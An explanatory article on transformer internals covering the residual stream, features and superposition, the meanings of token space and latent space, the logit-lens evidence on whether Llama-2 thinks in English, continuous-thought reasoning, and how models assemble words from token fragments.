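# How representations change from layer to layer in a transformer, and how token space differs from latent space

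## What is the residual stream?

The residual stream is the vector (a list of numbers) that a transformer keeps for one place in a text and adds to at every layer. A transformer is a type of neural network, and almost all of today's large language models are transformers. Given some text, such a model computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. To do this, it passes one vector for each place in the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each vector starts out representing a single word or fragment without any context, and by the end of the stack it contains what the model needs to predict the next one.

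What happens in between is a central subject of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by its internal workings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) points out that people design the training procedure but do not choose what a model learns from it, so the layers come without documentation. Researchers disagree about whether successive layers refine one guess about the next word or do different kinds of work, and about how much of the intermediate vectors they can translate into words.

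### One sentence through the model

A tokenizer first cuts a text such as "She rowed to the bank" into tokens, which are entries in a fixed list called the vocabulary. Common words are usually single tokens, while others are split into several. In *Uncovering Uncertainty in Transformer Inference*, a study of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL, Brothers, Tien and colleagues (2024) dropped 29 idioms from their test set because the last word took more than one token, as with "help" plus "ful". If each of the five words in "She rowed to the bank" is one token, the input has five positions, which are places in the sequence that each hold one token.

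The model next looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds one learned vector of d numbers per vocabulary entry. At this stage "bank" has the same vector in a text about rivers as in a text about loans. The model also needs information about word order. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) explains that GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's vector, whereas Meta's LLaMA models rotate certain vectors inside the attention step by an amount that depends on position.

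Then come the layers. Each has an attention sublayer followed by an MLP sublayer. Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. At every position, a head multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", it takes the dot product of the query at "bank" with the key at each position so far, turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one (with a function called softmax), and averages the values using those weights. Following Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, one can write the head's output at position i as

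$$\text{head}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the vector at position j, $A_{ij}$ is the weight that position i gives to position j, $W_V$ produces the values, and $W_O$ maps their average back to d numbers. If the head gives "rowed" most of the weight, information derived from "rowed" lands in the vector at "bank", where later layers can use it to favour the riverside sense.

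The condition j ≤ i holds because models that generate text from left to right mask out later positions, so information moves only from earlier positions to later ones. At every layer, the vector at "rowed" contains no information from "bank", and the vector at "She" depends only on "She".

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that the model applies to each position separately and in the same way. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang et al., 2020) describes the basic version, which multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets all negative results to zero (an operation known as ReLU), and multiplies by another matrix. The intermediate vector typically has four times as many numbers, or neurons, as the input vector. When the MLP processes "bank", the only information it has about "rowed" is what attention has already brought to that position. The remaining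 steps also act on one position at a time, so context can enter only through attention.

Before each sublayer the model normalizes a copy of the vector, so that the sublayer receives numbers on a steady scale. Layer normalization subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

$$\text{LayerNorm}(v) = \gamma\,\frac{v - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

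Many recent models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which leaves out the mean.

After the last layer, the model normalizes each vector once more and applies the unembedding, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector of d numbers, called a token direction. The model takes the dot product of the final vector with every row, which gives one score per token, and softmax turns these vocabulary scores (also called logits) into probabilities. The model uses the final vector at "bank" to predict the sixth token, perhaps "and" or a full stop. It also makes a prediction at each of the other four positions. At "rowed", for example, it predicts what follows "She rowed". During training, all five predictions count towards the loss, the number that measures how badly the model predicted.

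### The update equations

Put together, one layer takes four lines. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write them like this for the Llama and Qwen models they study:

$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_l))$$
$$\hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$
$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l))$$
$$h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

For a text of T tokens, the sequence state after l layers is a table $h_l$ with T rows and d columns. The initial state $h_0$ holds the embeddings. Each row is a hidden state, and the d-dimensional space containing the hidden states is the latent space.

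In these equations, normalization changes only the copy of $h_l$ that enters a sublayer, not $h_l$ itself. Most modern models use this arrangement, called pre-norm. The original 2017 transformer was post-norm, meaning that it normalized after each addition, rescaling the whole running total. Xiong and colleagues showed that at the start of training, the gradients (which determine how each weight changes) are large near the output of a post-norm model, so training has to begin with tiny steps, a phase called warm-up. On a German-to-English translation task, a post-norm model scored only 8.45 without warm-up and about 34 with it on BLEU, which measures overlap with reference translations. Pre-norm models without warm-up performed comparably to the post-norm model with it.

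Pre-norm also has a consequence for anyone who wants to look inside. Substituting each line of the equations into the next gives, for a model with L layers,

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

The final hidden state at a position is its embedding plus the output of every sublayer. The hidden state at an intermediate layer is the same sum, taken only up to that layer. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) derived this form for image-recognition networks and contrasted it with a plain network, where each layer's output replaces its input and the result, ignoring the nonlinear steps, is a long product of matrices.

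Because each hidden state is a sum, subtracting one from the next gives exactly what a layer contributed, $a_l + m_l$. A token's score also splits into one piece per term of the sum, once the scale of the final normalization is fixed, because the unembedding only takes dot products. Every hidden state has the right shape for the unembedding, which allows methods called lenses to convert intermediate hidden states into vocabulary scores. The model is still nonlinear, since each $a_l$ and $m_l$ is a nonlinear function of what earlier layers added.

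LLaMA-7B, one of the models that Ning and colleagues examined, has 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The final hidden state at a position is therefore a sum of 65 vectors: the embedding, 32 attention outputs and 32 MLP outputs. For a ten-token prompt, the sequence state at one layer is a 10 × 4,096 table, or 40,960 numbers. To predict one token, the model produces 33 such tables, one for the embeddings and one after each layer, which hold about 1.35 million numbers in all.

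### The stream as shared memory

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic describe the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own. A sublayer "reads" from it by multiplying the current vector by a matrix and "writes" to it by adding its output. What layer 3 writes is still in the sum at layer 20, so no layer in between has to relay it. One can compute the strength of the link between two sublayers from the weights alone, by multiplying the earlier sublayer's output matrix by the later one's input matrix. Elhage and colleagues call the product virtual weights. If it is close to zero, the later sublayer reads almost nothing of what the earlier one wrote.

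The residual stream works as a memory only if different pieces of information can be kept separate. An attention head reads and writes in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so in a stream with thousands of dimensions two heads can write without interfering with each other. What a sublayer adds stays in the stream until a later sublayer adds its negative. Some MLP neurons may do this kind of clean-up, since their output weights point almost opposite to their input weights, so they subtract the pattern that activates them. Space in the stream is still scarce. Halfway through a 50-layer model with MLPs four times as wide as the stream, the earlier layers have 100 MLP neurons for every dimension of the stream, and the later layers have about as many, which can receive information only through the stream.

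The architecture makes the layers of any pre-norm transformer read from and write to the residual stream, although normalization rescales each read by a factor that varies with the hidden state. The 2021 paper gives less evidence about how trained models use this memory, since its detailed analysis covers toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs.

That paper also explains that the residual stream has no preferred coordinate axes. Rotating the whole space, and rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, would leave the model's outputs unchanged. This affects how researchers study hidden states, because there is no particular reason for a single number in one, such as the 1,207th, to mean anything by itself.

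### Features and superposition

Researchers therefore look for directions instead of single numbers. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the subject being plural, and researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in latent space. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if the vector has the form $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature i and $x_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. For example, attention might represent the river sense of "bank" by adding a vector in some "water" direction. The classic example comes from older word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The features may depend on the text in complicated ways, and only the step from features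 to vector has to be linear. Whether that step is linear is still unsettled. Barez and colleagues list linear representation among the field's core hypotheses, and Ning and colleagues cite work on features that do not fit on a single line.

A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. In superposition, a model uses these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, because an active feature also registers weakly as other features. "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other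 three. When each feature was rare, the network represented more than two. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere, and a ReLU at the output filters out small errors. In a related experiment with twenty features and five dimensions, the extra features first appeared as pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Some overlap is unavoidable, however, because the 32,000 token directions of LLaMA-7B cannot all be perpendicular in 4,096 dimensions.

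### Where residual connections came from

Residual connections are older than transformers, and people introduced them to make deep networks trainable. Around 2015, stacking more layers often made a network worse. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, responded with gates, an idea they took from LSTMs, an earlier type of network for sequences. A highway layer computes

$$y = T \cdot H(x) + (1 - T) \cdot x$$

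where H is the ordinary layer and T is a learned gate between 0 and 1. When T is near 0, the input passes through almost unchanged. On a task of recognizing handwritten digits, plain networks became much harder to train as depth grew from 10 to 100 layers, while highway networks did not seem to suffer at all.

Later that year, *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He et al., 2015) removed the gates and simply added the input to the output, $F(x) + x$. The result is called a residual network, or ResNet, because F only has to learn the difference between the desired output and the input. Without these connections, a 34-layer network had higher training error than an 18-layer one, so overfitting wasn't the cause, and it misclassified 28.54% of validation images against 27.94%. This was puzzling because the deeper network could have fit the training data at least as well by copying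 the 18 layers and having the others pass their input along. With the connections added, the 34-layer network did better, misclassifying 25.03% against 27.88%. A residual layer can easily learn to pass its input along, because F only has to output zero, while a plain layer has to learn to reproduce the input, which is hard.

In 2016, Kaiming He and colleagues showed that networks train better when residual connections give gradients an unobstructed path back through the layers. Because each layer's output is added to its input, the gradient at any layer includes a term that arrives directly from the end of the network without passing through any weights. In their 110-layer network, multiplying the input by 0.5 at each of the 54 residual connections would shrink that term by a factor of 2<sup>54</sup>. When they tried this, training either failed or, with the layer outputs halved as well,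 ended at 12.35% error instead of 6.61%. They thought it unlikely, however, that vanishing gradients (training signals that shrink to nothing on their way back through the layers) explained why their networks without residual connections trained poorly, since normalization had kept the gradients in those networks healthy. People still often say that residual connections cured vanishing gradients.

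Transformers took over the plain addition in 2017, and it remained the norm for years. Some recent models depart from it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes models that keep several parallel streams at each position and update them by

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\, F_l(A_l X_l)$$

Here each row of $X_l$ is one stream, $A_l$ combines the streams into a single input for the layer, $C_l$ distributes the output among them, and $B_l$ mixes them. Earlier versions of this design were unstable in training. *mHC* (2025), also from DeepSeek, addressed this by restricting $B_l$ to nonnegative matrices whose rows and columns each sum to one. Mixing then leaves the total across the streams unchanged, so the total is still a running sum of layer outputs, though with weights that depend on the input. Attention residuals differ more from the original residual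 stream, because they replace the fixed sum with a learned weighted average of earlier outputs for each sublayer (*Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, 2026).

According to *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and do not transfer directly to models with several. Findings about hidden states in GPT-2, Llama or Qwen need to be tested on multi-stream models before anyone applies them there.

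## What do "token space" and "latent space" mean?

Latent space is the space of hidden states, but researchers use "token space" for several things, so the two terms can mark four different contrasts. For example, the claim that a model leaves token space in its middle layers is trivially true if token space means text, since no hidden state is text. The claim is false for most models if token space means the part of latent space that the token directions span, because those directions normally span all of it.

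### Four contrasts

In one usage, token space is the space of vocabulary scores, and latent space is the space of hidden states. A hidden state of Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, and the unembedding turns it into 32,000 scores. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing facts in transformers, follows this usage when it states that "any residual stream vector can be projected back into the vocabulary space". *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) described the same operation under another name. The two spaces have different dimensions, so asking how close a hidden state is to token space makes no sense in this usage.

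Another contrast is within latent space, between the token directions and all other directions. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the middle layers of Meta's Llama-2 work in a "concept space" of abstract meanings, which is partly at right angles to a "language-specific 'token space'". In this sense, one can ask how close a hidden state is to the tokens, because both are vectors of d numbers. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) also places tokens in latent space, under the heading "Token Space and Embedding", but as a finite set of separate points, one for each input embedding.

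Sometimes "token" means a position in the sequence. In *GeoLAN*, Pan and Woodard (2026) write that "the evolution of the i-th token is modeled as a differentiable curve", meaning the path that one row of the sequence state takes through the layers. They call the collection of all positions at one layer the representation field. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) also treats "token" as one dimension of the hidden states, alongside layer and feature, and reports that an average over positions captured meaning better than any single position.

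The last contrast is between two ways a model can get from a question to an answer. It can write its reasoning as text, which the survey *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the explicit or verbal space. Or it can pass vectors from one step to the next without choosing words, so that, as *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (2026) puts it, "an entire reasoning step happens in latent space between two text tokens".

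| Contrast | Questions that depend on it |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary scores and hidden states | What do intermediate layers show when read as words? Does each layer refine the same guess? Do the layers fall into stages? Do later layers compute anything new? What does a vocabulary reading miss? |
| Token directions and the rest of latent space | Does a direction mean the same thing at every layer? How much of a hidden state is about words the model could say? |
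| One position's vector and the whole sequence state | How does context enter a token's vector? Is one position's vector enough? |
| Written reasoning and reasoning in vectors | How does a model carry its reasoning from one step to the next? |

### Token directions normally span all of latent space

In most models, the token directions together span all of latent space, so information the model isn't about to output can't lie outside their span.

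The unembedding U is a matrix with d columns and v rows, and its rows are the token directions. The smallest linear space that contains these directions is their span, the set of all weighted sums of the rows. The span is all of latent space if U has d linearly independent rows, meaning rows that are not weighted sums of one another. With fewer, some nonzero vector n would be at right angles to every row, so that Un = 0. In Llama-2-7B, d is 4,096 and v is 32,000. Random rows would meet the condition with certainty. Trained rows are not random and might not meet it, but Wendler and colleagues report that U does have d independent rows in Llama-2.

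Every hidden state is therefore a weighted sum of token directions. The full list of scores also preserves all the information in the normalized hidden state. If two normalized hidden states h and h′ had the same scores, then U(h − h′) would be zero, so h and h′ would have to be equal. Someone who looks only at the ten highest-scoring tokens may miss most of what a hidden state contains, but the other 31,990 scores contain the rest.

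A model could come close to having a missing direction without quite having one. The singular values of U show how close. They belong to d perpendicular directions, and each tells how far the scores move, in total, when the hidden state moves one unit along its direction. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, computed them for ten models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families, with the scale of the final normalization included. Qwen3-8B, for example, has 151,936 rows of 4,096 numbers. The values declined smoothly towards the weakest directions, with no gap that could mark the edge of a token subspace. Only the two Qwen models had any values near zero, two in one and three in the other. (In models with layer normalization one more direction drops out, because subtracting the mean removes it before the unembedding.)

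GPT-2 is more of an exception. According to *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024), the singular values of its unembedding matrix fall sharply to nearly zero around the 755th of 768, which leaves about a dozen directions with almost no direct effect on any token's score. Certain neurons write almost exclusively into these directions, and they still affect the output because they make the hidden state longer. The final normalization then shrinks everything else in the hidden state, which makes the model's prediction less confident.

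### Drawing the line by degree

Suppose that latent space is a plane and that the vocabulary has three tokens, with directions of length one at 0, 10 and −10 degrees. These span the plane. The vertical vector (0, 1), for instance, is 2.88 times the 10-degree direction minus 2.88 times the −10-degree direction. Yet it is almost at right angles to all three. The squared cosine of the angle between two vectors is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are parallel. Its average over the three tokens is

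$$\frac{0 + 0.030 + 0.030}{3} \approx 0.02$$

for the vertical vector and

$$\frac{1 + 0.970 + 0.970}{3} \approx 0.98$$

for the horizontal one. Alignment with the tokens can therefore differ enormously between vectors that both lie in their span.

Token space can also be distinguished from latent space by sparsity, counting only vectors that are close to a sum of a few token directions with nonnegative weights. Producing the vertical vector takes two large weights of opposite sign that mostly cancel out, and no combination with nonnegative weights produces it. In a real model, any hidden state is a weighted sum of at most d token directions, but only some hidden states are close to a nonnegative sum of, for example, ten. J-space uses this criterion with the vectors of the Jacobian lens in place of token directions. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026)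 uses such sums to describe what a direction disposes a model to say.

Another way to define a token subspace is to look at what parts of the model do with a vector, without using the unembedding. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) does this for Llama-2-7B. Some attention heads copy the exact form of earlier words, while others copy their meaning. The product of a head's value and output matrices extracts the information that the head would pass on from any hidden state. The token subspace is what the form-copying heads extract. Because each head works in only a few dimensions, this subspace can be much smaller than latent space.

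These criteria can conflict with each other, or with how much a vector affects the prediction. If both vectors in the plane are stretched to length 10, the horizontal one gives the tokens scores of 10, 9.85 and 9.85, which softmax turns into 37%, 32% and 32%. The vertical one gives scores of 0, 1.74 and −1.74, and the 10-degree token gets 83%. The poorly aligned vector affects the prediction far more here because softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

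Xu found a similar effect in trained models. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are likely, and a small change in the difference between their scores can change which is more probable. For each of about a thousand texts per model, Xu took the part of the final hidden state that lay in the weakest 5% of singular directions and replaced it with an average over other texts. This moved the scores less than random changes of the same length did, but it changed the most probable token in 25 to 48% of texts, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 29% for the random changes. The difference between the two leading tokens lay disproportionately in those weak directions. A direction's singular value reflects its effect on the scores of all tokens equally, and nearly all tokens are implausible in any given context, so a weak direction can still affect which of the leading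 tokens is most probable.

This is a problem for methods that treat the weak directions as unrelated to output. *HARP* (2025) divides latent space into a semantic part, which the unembedding projects to tokens, and a perpendicular reasoning part that does not directly affect the output. In a model whose token directions span latent space, the unembedding does not separate these parts, so researchers have to choose a cut-off. When Xu removed the weakest directions, defined as in *HARP*, from the final hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, the top token changed more often than after random removals of equal length.

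Weak directions do seem to have a role of their own inside the network. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, split each hidden state into a visible part and a "dark" part, again the weakest 5% of directions. In four consecutive layers of Qwen3-8B, they shuffled the dark parts among the positions of a text, leaving the first position alone. The text contained a false statement, and they measured how often the model preferred the answer given there to the one it had learned in training. On one dataset, the shuffle reduced this rate from 88% to 22%. Shuffling stronger directions, chosen to do equal damage to general text prediction, reduced it only to 81%. On yes/no questions about cities, with no text to consult, shuffling the dark parts lowered accuracy from 100% to 99%, while shuffling the stronger directions lowered it to 83%. The effect was much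 weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the preference for the text fell from 83% to 65%.

A direction can therefore play a real part in the residual stream's computation and have almost no effect on the output, as *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also argues. Even a very small effect may still matter, though, because Xu found that small changes in the scores can change a prediction a lot.

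### Does Llama-2 think in English?

Wendler and colleagues used alignment with token directions to test whether Llama-2 models translate other languages into English internally. Many people assumed they did, because the models work in many languages even though nearly 90% of their training text was English. One 2023 news report described a machine that "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". The study covered the three Llama-2 models, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers and hidden states of 4,096, 5,120 and 8,192 numbers, respectively.

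In the main task, the prompt gave four French, German or Russian words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth word, such as "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate. All 139 Chinese words in the study were single tokens with single-token English equivalents, so the researchers could follow both the Chinese and English versions of the answer through the layers. After each layer, they applied the logit lens to the hidden state at the last position, using the model's own final normalization and unembedding to convert it into vocabulary scores. In two other tasks, the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill in a word missing from a sentence.

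In all three models, neither the Chinese answer nor its English equivalent had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers during the translation and missing-word tasks. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. When the model only had to repeat a word, the probability of the Chinese word rose alongside that of the English word from the start. For French, German and Russian words, fewer of which are single tokens, English still came first. Wendler and colleagues suspect that this detour through English is weaker where a language has tokens of its own.

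To find out what else the hidden states contained, they defined a quantity called token energy:

$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_{t}\cos^2(h, w_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(w_s, w_t)}$$

Here h is the hidden state and $w_t$ is the direction of token t. The numerator is the average squared cosine between h and the token directions, as in the example in the plane. The denominator is the same average between pairs of token directions, so a typical token direction has an energy of about 1. In the example, the vertical vector has an energy of 0.14 and the horizontal one has an energy of 1.01. The measure is informative only because token directions bunch together. If they pointed evenly in all directions, every vector would have an energy of exactly 1. In Llama-2-70B they do bunch together, with half of their variance lying along a quarter of their principal components, the perpendicular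 directions in which they vary most.

When the 70B model translated into Chinese, the measurements fell into three phases. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and would be about 15 bits if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely.

| Layers | Entropy | Token energy | Language with the higher probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | about 20% | neither |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | about 20% | English |
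| 71–80 | low | rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

The hidden states in layers 41 to 70 are poorly aligned with the tokens but still give confident predictions because they are long. Normalized hidden states in this model have a length of about 90, and token directions have a length of about 1.5, so a cosine of only 0.1 with one token gives that token a score of nearly 14. If every other token scored zero, that token would have a probability of more than 95%.

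Wendler and colleagues concluded that the early layers build a representation of the input, the middle layers work with concepts, and the last layers turn a concept into a word of the target language. On this account, English words rank highest in the middle layers because the concepts lie closer to English words, a result of training mostly on English. The "model's internal lingua franca is not English but concepts", though the concepts have an English bias.

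The measurements support only part of this account. Low token energy shows that most of a middle-layer hidden state is unlike the model's token directions, but not that the remainder consists of concepts. The study acknowledges that little is known about the structure of the proposed concept space. Both the logit lens and token energy also rely on the unembedding, which the model applies only after the last layer, so token directions may not mean the same thing at layer 50 as they do after the last layer.

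### What later work found

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, presents the 2024 result as a general one, describing an "English-centric bottleneck in multilingual settings". Later studies suggest that the size of the English bias depends on the model. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to the first token of a model's written reasoning and found that Qwen-3 shifted to English tokens at an earlier layer than two models trained for Japanese. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tracked how the rank of the correct answer to maths problems changed from layer to layer. The pattern was most similar to the English one in languages with plenty of training data, which the paper takes as a sign of convergence on an English-centred pathway. But two languages would also show similar patterns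 if the model processed both in a way that was specific to neither.

The results also depend on the method. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) examined up to 12 models and 27 languages, and compared methods for identifying the language of the same hidden states. The logit lens gave much more probability to English than the other methods did. The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction for each layer, favoured the language of the task. So did a method that doesn't use the unembedding and instead compares a hidden state with the typical hidden states of each language. None of these methods is neutral. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, and Wendler and colleagues had avoided it because it would erase the detour they were looking for. Bayazit and colleagues point out that nobody can observe a model's "latent language"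 directly to settle which method is right.

They did confirm the English detour in Llama-2, even for translations between two other languages. It was weaker in Aya-23, a more multilingual model, and weaker still in Apertus, the most multilingual of the three. They also cite 2025 experiments by Clément Dumas and colleagues, who used activation patching, which replaces a hidden state with one from another run, to partly separate the concept from the output language. This result fits a concept space better than an internal English translation. "Llama-2 thinks in English" fairly describes the model's intermediate vocabulary scores on such prompts, but the evidence doesn't support saying the same of its hidden states as a whole, or of models trained on a more even mix of languages.

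### Reasoning in continuous vectors

In chain-of-thought, a model writes out its reasoning, choosing one token at each step and taking that token's embedding as its next input. Continuous-thought methods skip the choice of a token. In Coconut, a 2024 method, the last layer's hidden state at one position becomes the input vector at the next, in place of a token embedding. After a number of these steps, the model returns to writing text. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes the general step as $e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the last hidden state, $e_{t+1}$ is the next input, and $g$ either leaves the vector unchanged or is a learned function. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) also describes Soft Thinking, which feeds back an average of the token embeddings weighted by their probabilities, and SoftCoT, which gets its vectors from a small separate model.

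Reasoning in latent space is attractive because a hidden state can represent several plausible next steps at once, while a choice among 32,000 tokens passes on at most 15 bits. In written reasoning, attention at later positions can still draw on the keys and values that each layer computed at earlier positions, so *The Weight of Silence* (2026) slightly overstates the loss when it describes everything beyond the chosen token as lost. But information from the last layer can return to the first layer only through the chosen token.

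Opening that route creates a problem, because the first layer has only ever received token embeddings. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) found that last-layer hidden states and token embeddings occupy clearly separate regions, and suggests this mismatch as a reason for Coconut's limited performance. Some newer methods use vectors for only part of the reasoning. *A*-Thought-V2* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps as text the steps that lead directly towards the solution, and compresses each of the others, such as checks and corrections, into one vector. Compared with ordinary training on the same data, this raised Qwen3.6-27B's average accuracy on six maths and science benchmarks from 92.9% to 93.9% and shortened its responses by 16%.

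## How does context enter a token's vector?

Context enters a token's vector through attention. In the early layers, models combine most word fragments into words and names. By the end of those layers, the vector at the last token of a name often represents the whole name, and MLPs have begun to add facts about the person named. The vector also seems to lose some of the information it held earlier.

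### One name, layer by layer

In the text "Diana, Princess of Wales", the vector at "Wales" begins as the embedding of that one token. Attention only uses the current and earlier tokens, so "Wales" is the first position where the model can put the whole name together. At "Diana", the model can't yet use the later words to tell the princess from the Roman goddess.

Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, found a way to make a model describe such a vector in words. They ran the name through Vicuna-13B, a chat model based on Llama, and saved the hidden state at "Wales" after a given layer ℓ. They then gave the model a second prompt, which listed three other names with short descriptions and ended with a placeholder, "x". While the model processed this prompt, they replaced the hidden state at "x" with the saved one,

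$$h^{\ell}_{\text{x}} \leftarrow h^{\ell}_{\text{Wales}}$$

and let the model continue writing. The second prompt contains no part of Diana's name, so only the saved vector can tell the model whom or what to describe.

| Layer the vector came from | What the model described |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by queens |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
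| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles |

The vector incorporates the words of a name from last to first. For "Alexander the Great", the descriptions changed over successive layers from Great Britain to the Great Depression and then to Alexander. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024) noticed the same order in other names in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, and found that a 40-layer model typically identified the person, place or film before layer 20. The architecture does not force this order, because in "Diana, Princess of Wales", attention at "Wales" could reach "Diana" in the first layer.

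Ghandeharioun and colleagues also compared the model's descriptions with Wikipedia's for 200 well-known and 200 obscure subjects. The match improved over the first five layers and then slowly declined, and it was much poorer for the obscure subjects. The decline may come from the method, because when the swap happens at a later layer, the earlier layers have already processed the placeholder, and the words that follow can still attend to it.

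A good description also doesn't prove that the vector contained every fact in the description. The layers after the swap still run, and once the vector is enough to identify Diana, they can supply the dates of her life themselves. Patchscopes therefore shows when a vector is enough to identify someone, which may be earlier than when it contains facts about them.

### From fragments to words

The same problem arises inside single words. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Llama-2-7B's tokenizer splits into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these fragments means north or east. Researchers call the assembly of such fragments detokenization, and one account treats it as the first of four stages of processing.

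In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) first tested whether hidden states distinguish words from non-words. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made non-words by shuffling the tokens, keeping typical endings such as "ing" at the end. A simple classifier labelled each hidden state according to the four most similar training examples. Using the last token's hidden state, it was right 89% of the time at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers. Using the second-to-last token's hidden state, it reached only 61%.

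They next split words that are normally one token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and checked whether the vector at "ts" came to resemble the embedding of "cats". At layer 15, the original word was the closest entry in the embedding table in more than 80% of cases. When the split came from a typo, the figure was about 40%. Words that always take several tokens have no embedding of their own to compare with, so for these they used Patchscopes and asked the model to repeat the word. The model succeeded for 64% of words with vectors from layers 5 to 7, and failed for 23% with vectors from any layer.

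Attention from the last fragment of a split word to the fragment before it was strong in the first two or three layers and then fell by up to 90%. The full word could be decoded from the MLPs' outputs a few layers before it could be decoded from the hidden state. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that attention combines information from the fragments and that the MLPs then retrieve the word from an "inner lexicon" larger than the tokenizer's vocabulary.

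To test this, they removed the MLP outputs that most resembled the full word, which occurred in about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%. Some of this drop is expected, because removing outputs that point towards a word makes the vector less like that word. A second test is more convincing. The model correctly named the capital of a country 88% of the time when the country's name was split in two. Removing the outputs that resembled the country's name reduced this to 41%, while removing the same number of outputs at random reduced it to 74%.

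The assembled vectors are also good enough to use as input. Kaplan and colleagues converted them into new vocabulary entries without changing the model's existing weights, so each of these words took one token instead of several. This reduced the number of tokens in three sets of texts by 10.5 to 14.5%. On Wikipedia text, next-token prediction accuracy fell only slightly, from 52.2% to 51.9%.

### What attention brings and what the MLP does with it

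*Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026), which also splits single-token words, separates the two sublayers' contributions more cleanly. It measures how similar the last fragment's vector has become, by the second-to-last layer, to the intact word's vector. Some splits work much better than others. After "ad" plus "vanced", Llama-2-7B predicts almost the same continuations as after "advanced". After "advance" plus "d", it predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

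Busigin and Pinter paired successful splits with failed ones that shared a fragment. For example, "po" plus "or" works, while "err" plus "or" does not. Both end in "or", so any difference between the vectors at that fragment must have come through attention. The researchers copied the attention output at the shared fragment from the successful run into the failed one, at the second layer only. Over about 6,400 such pairs, this moved the final vector 53% of the way towards the successful word.

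In other pairs the first fragment was the same, as in "fo" plus "lder" (successful) and "fo" plus "od" (failed). Copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, because that output was nearly identical in both runs. Copying the second layer's MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore brings in information about the earlier fragment, and the MLP combines it with the current fragment.

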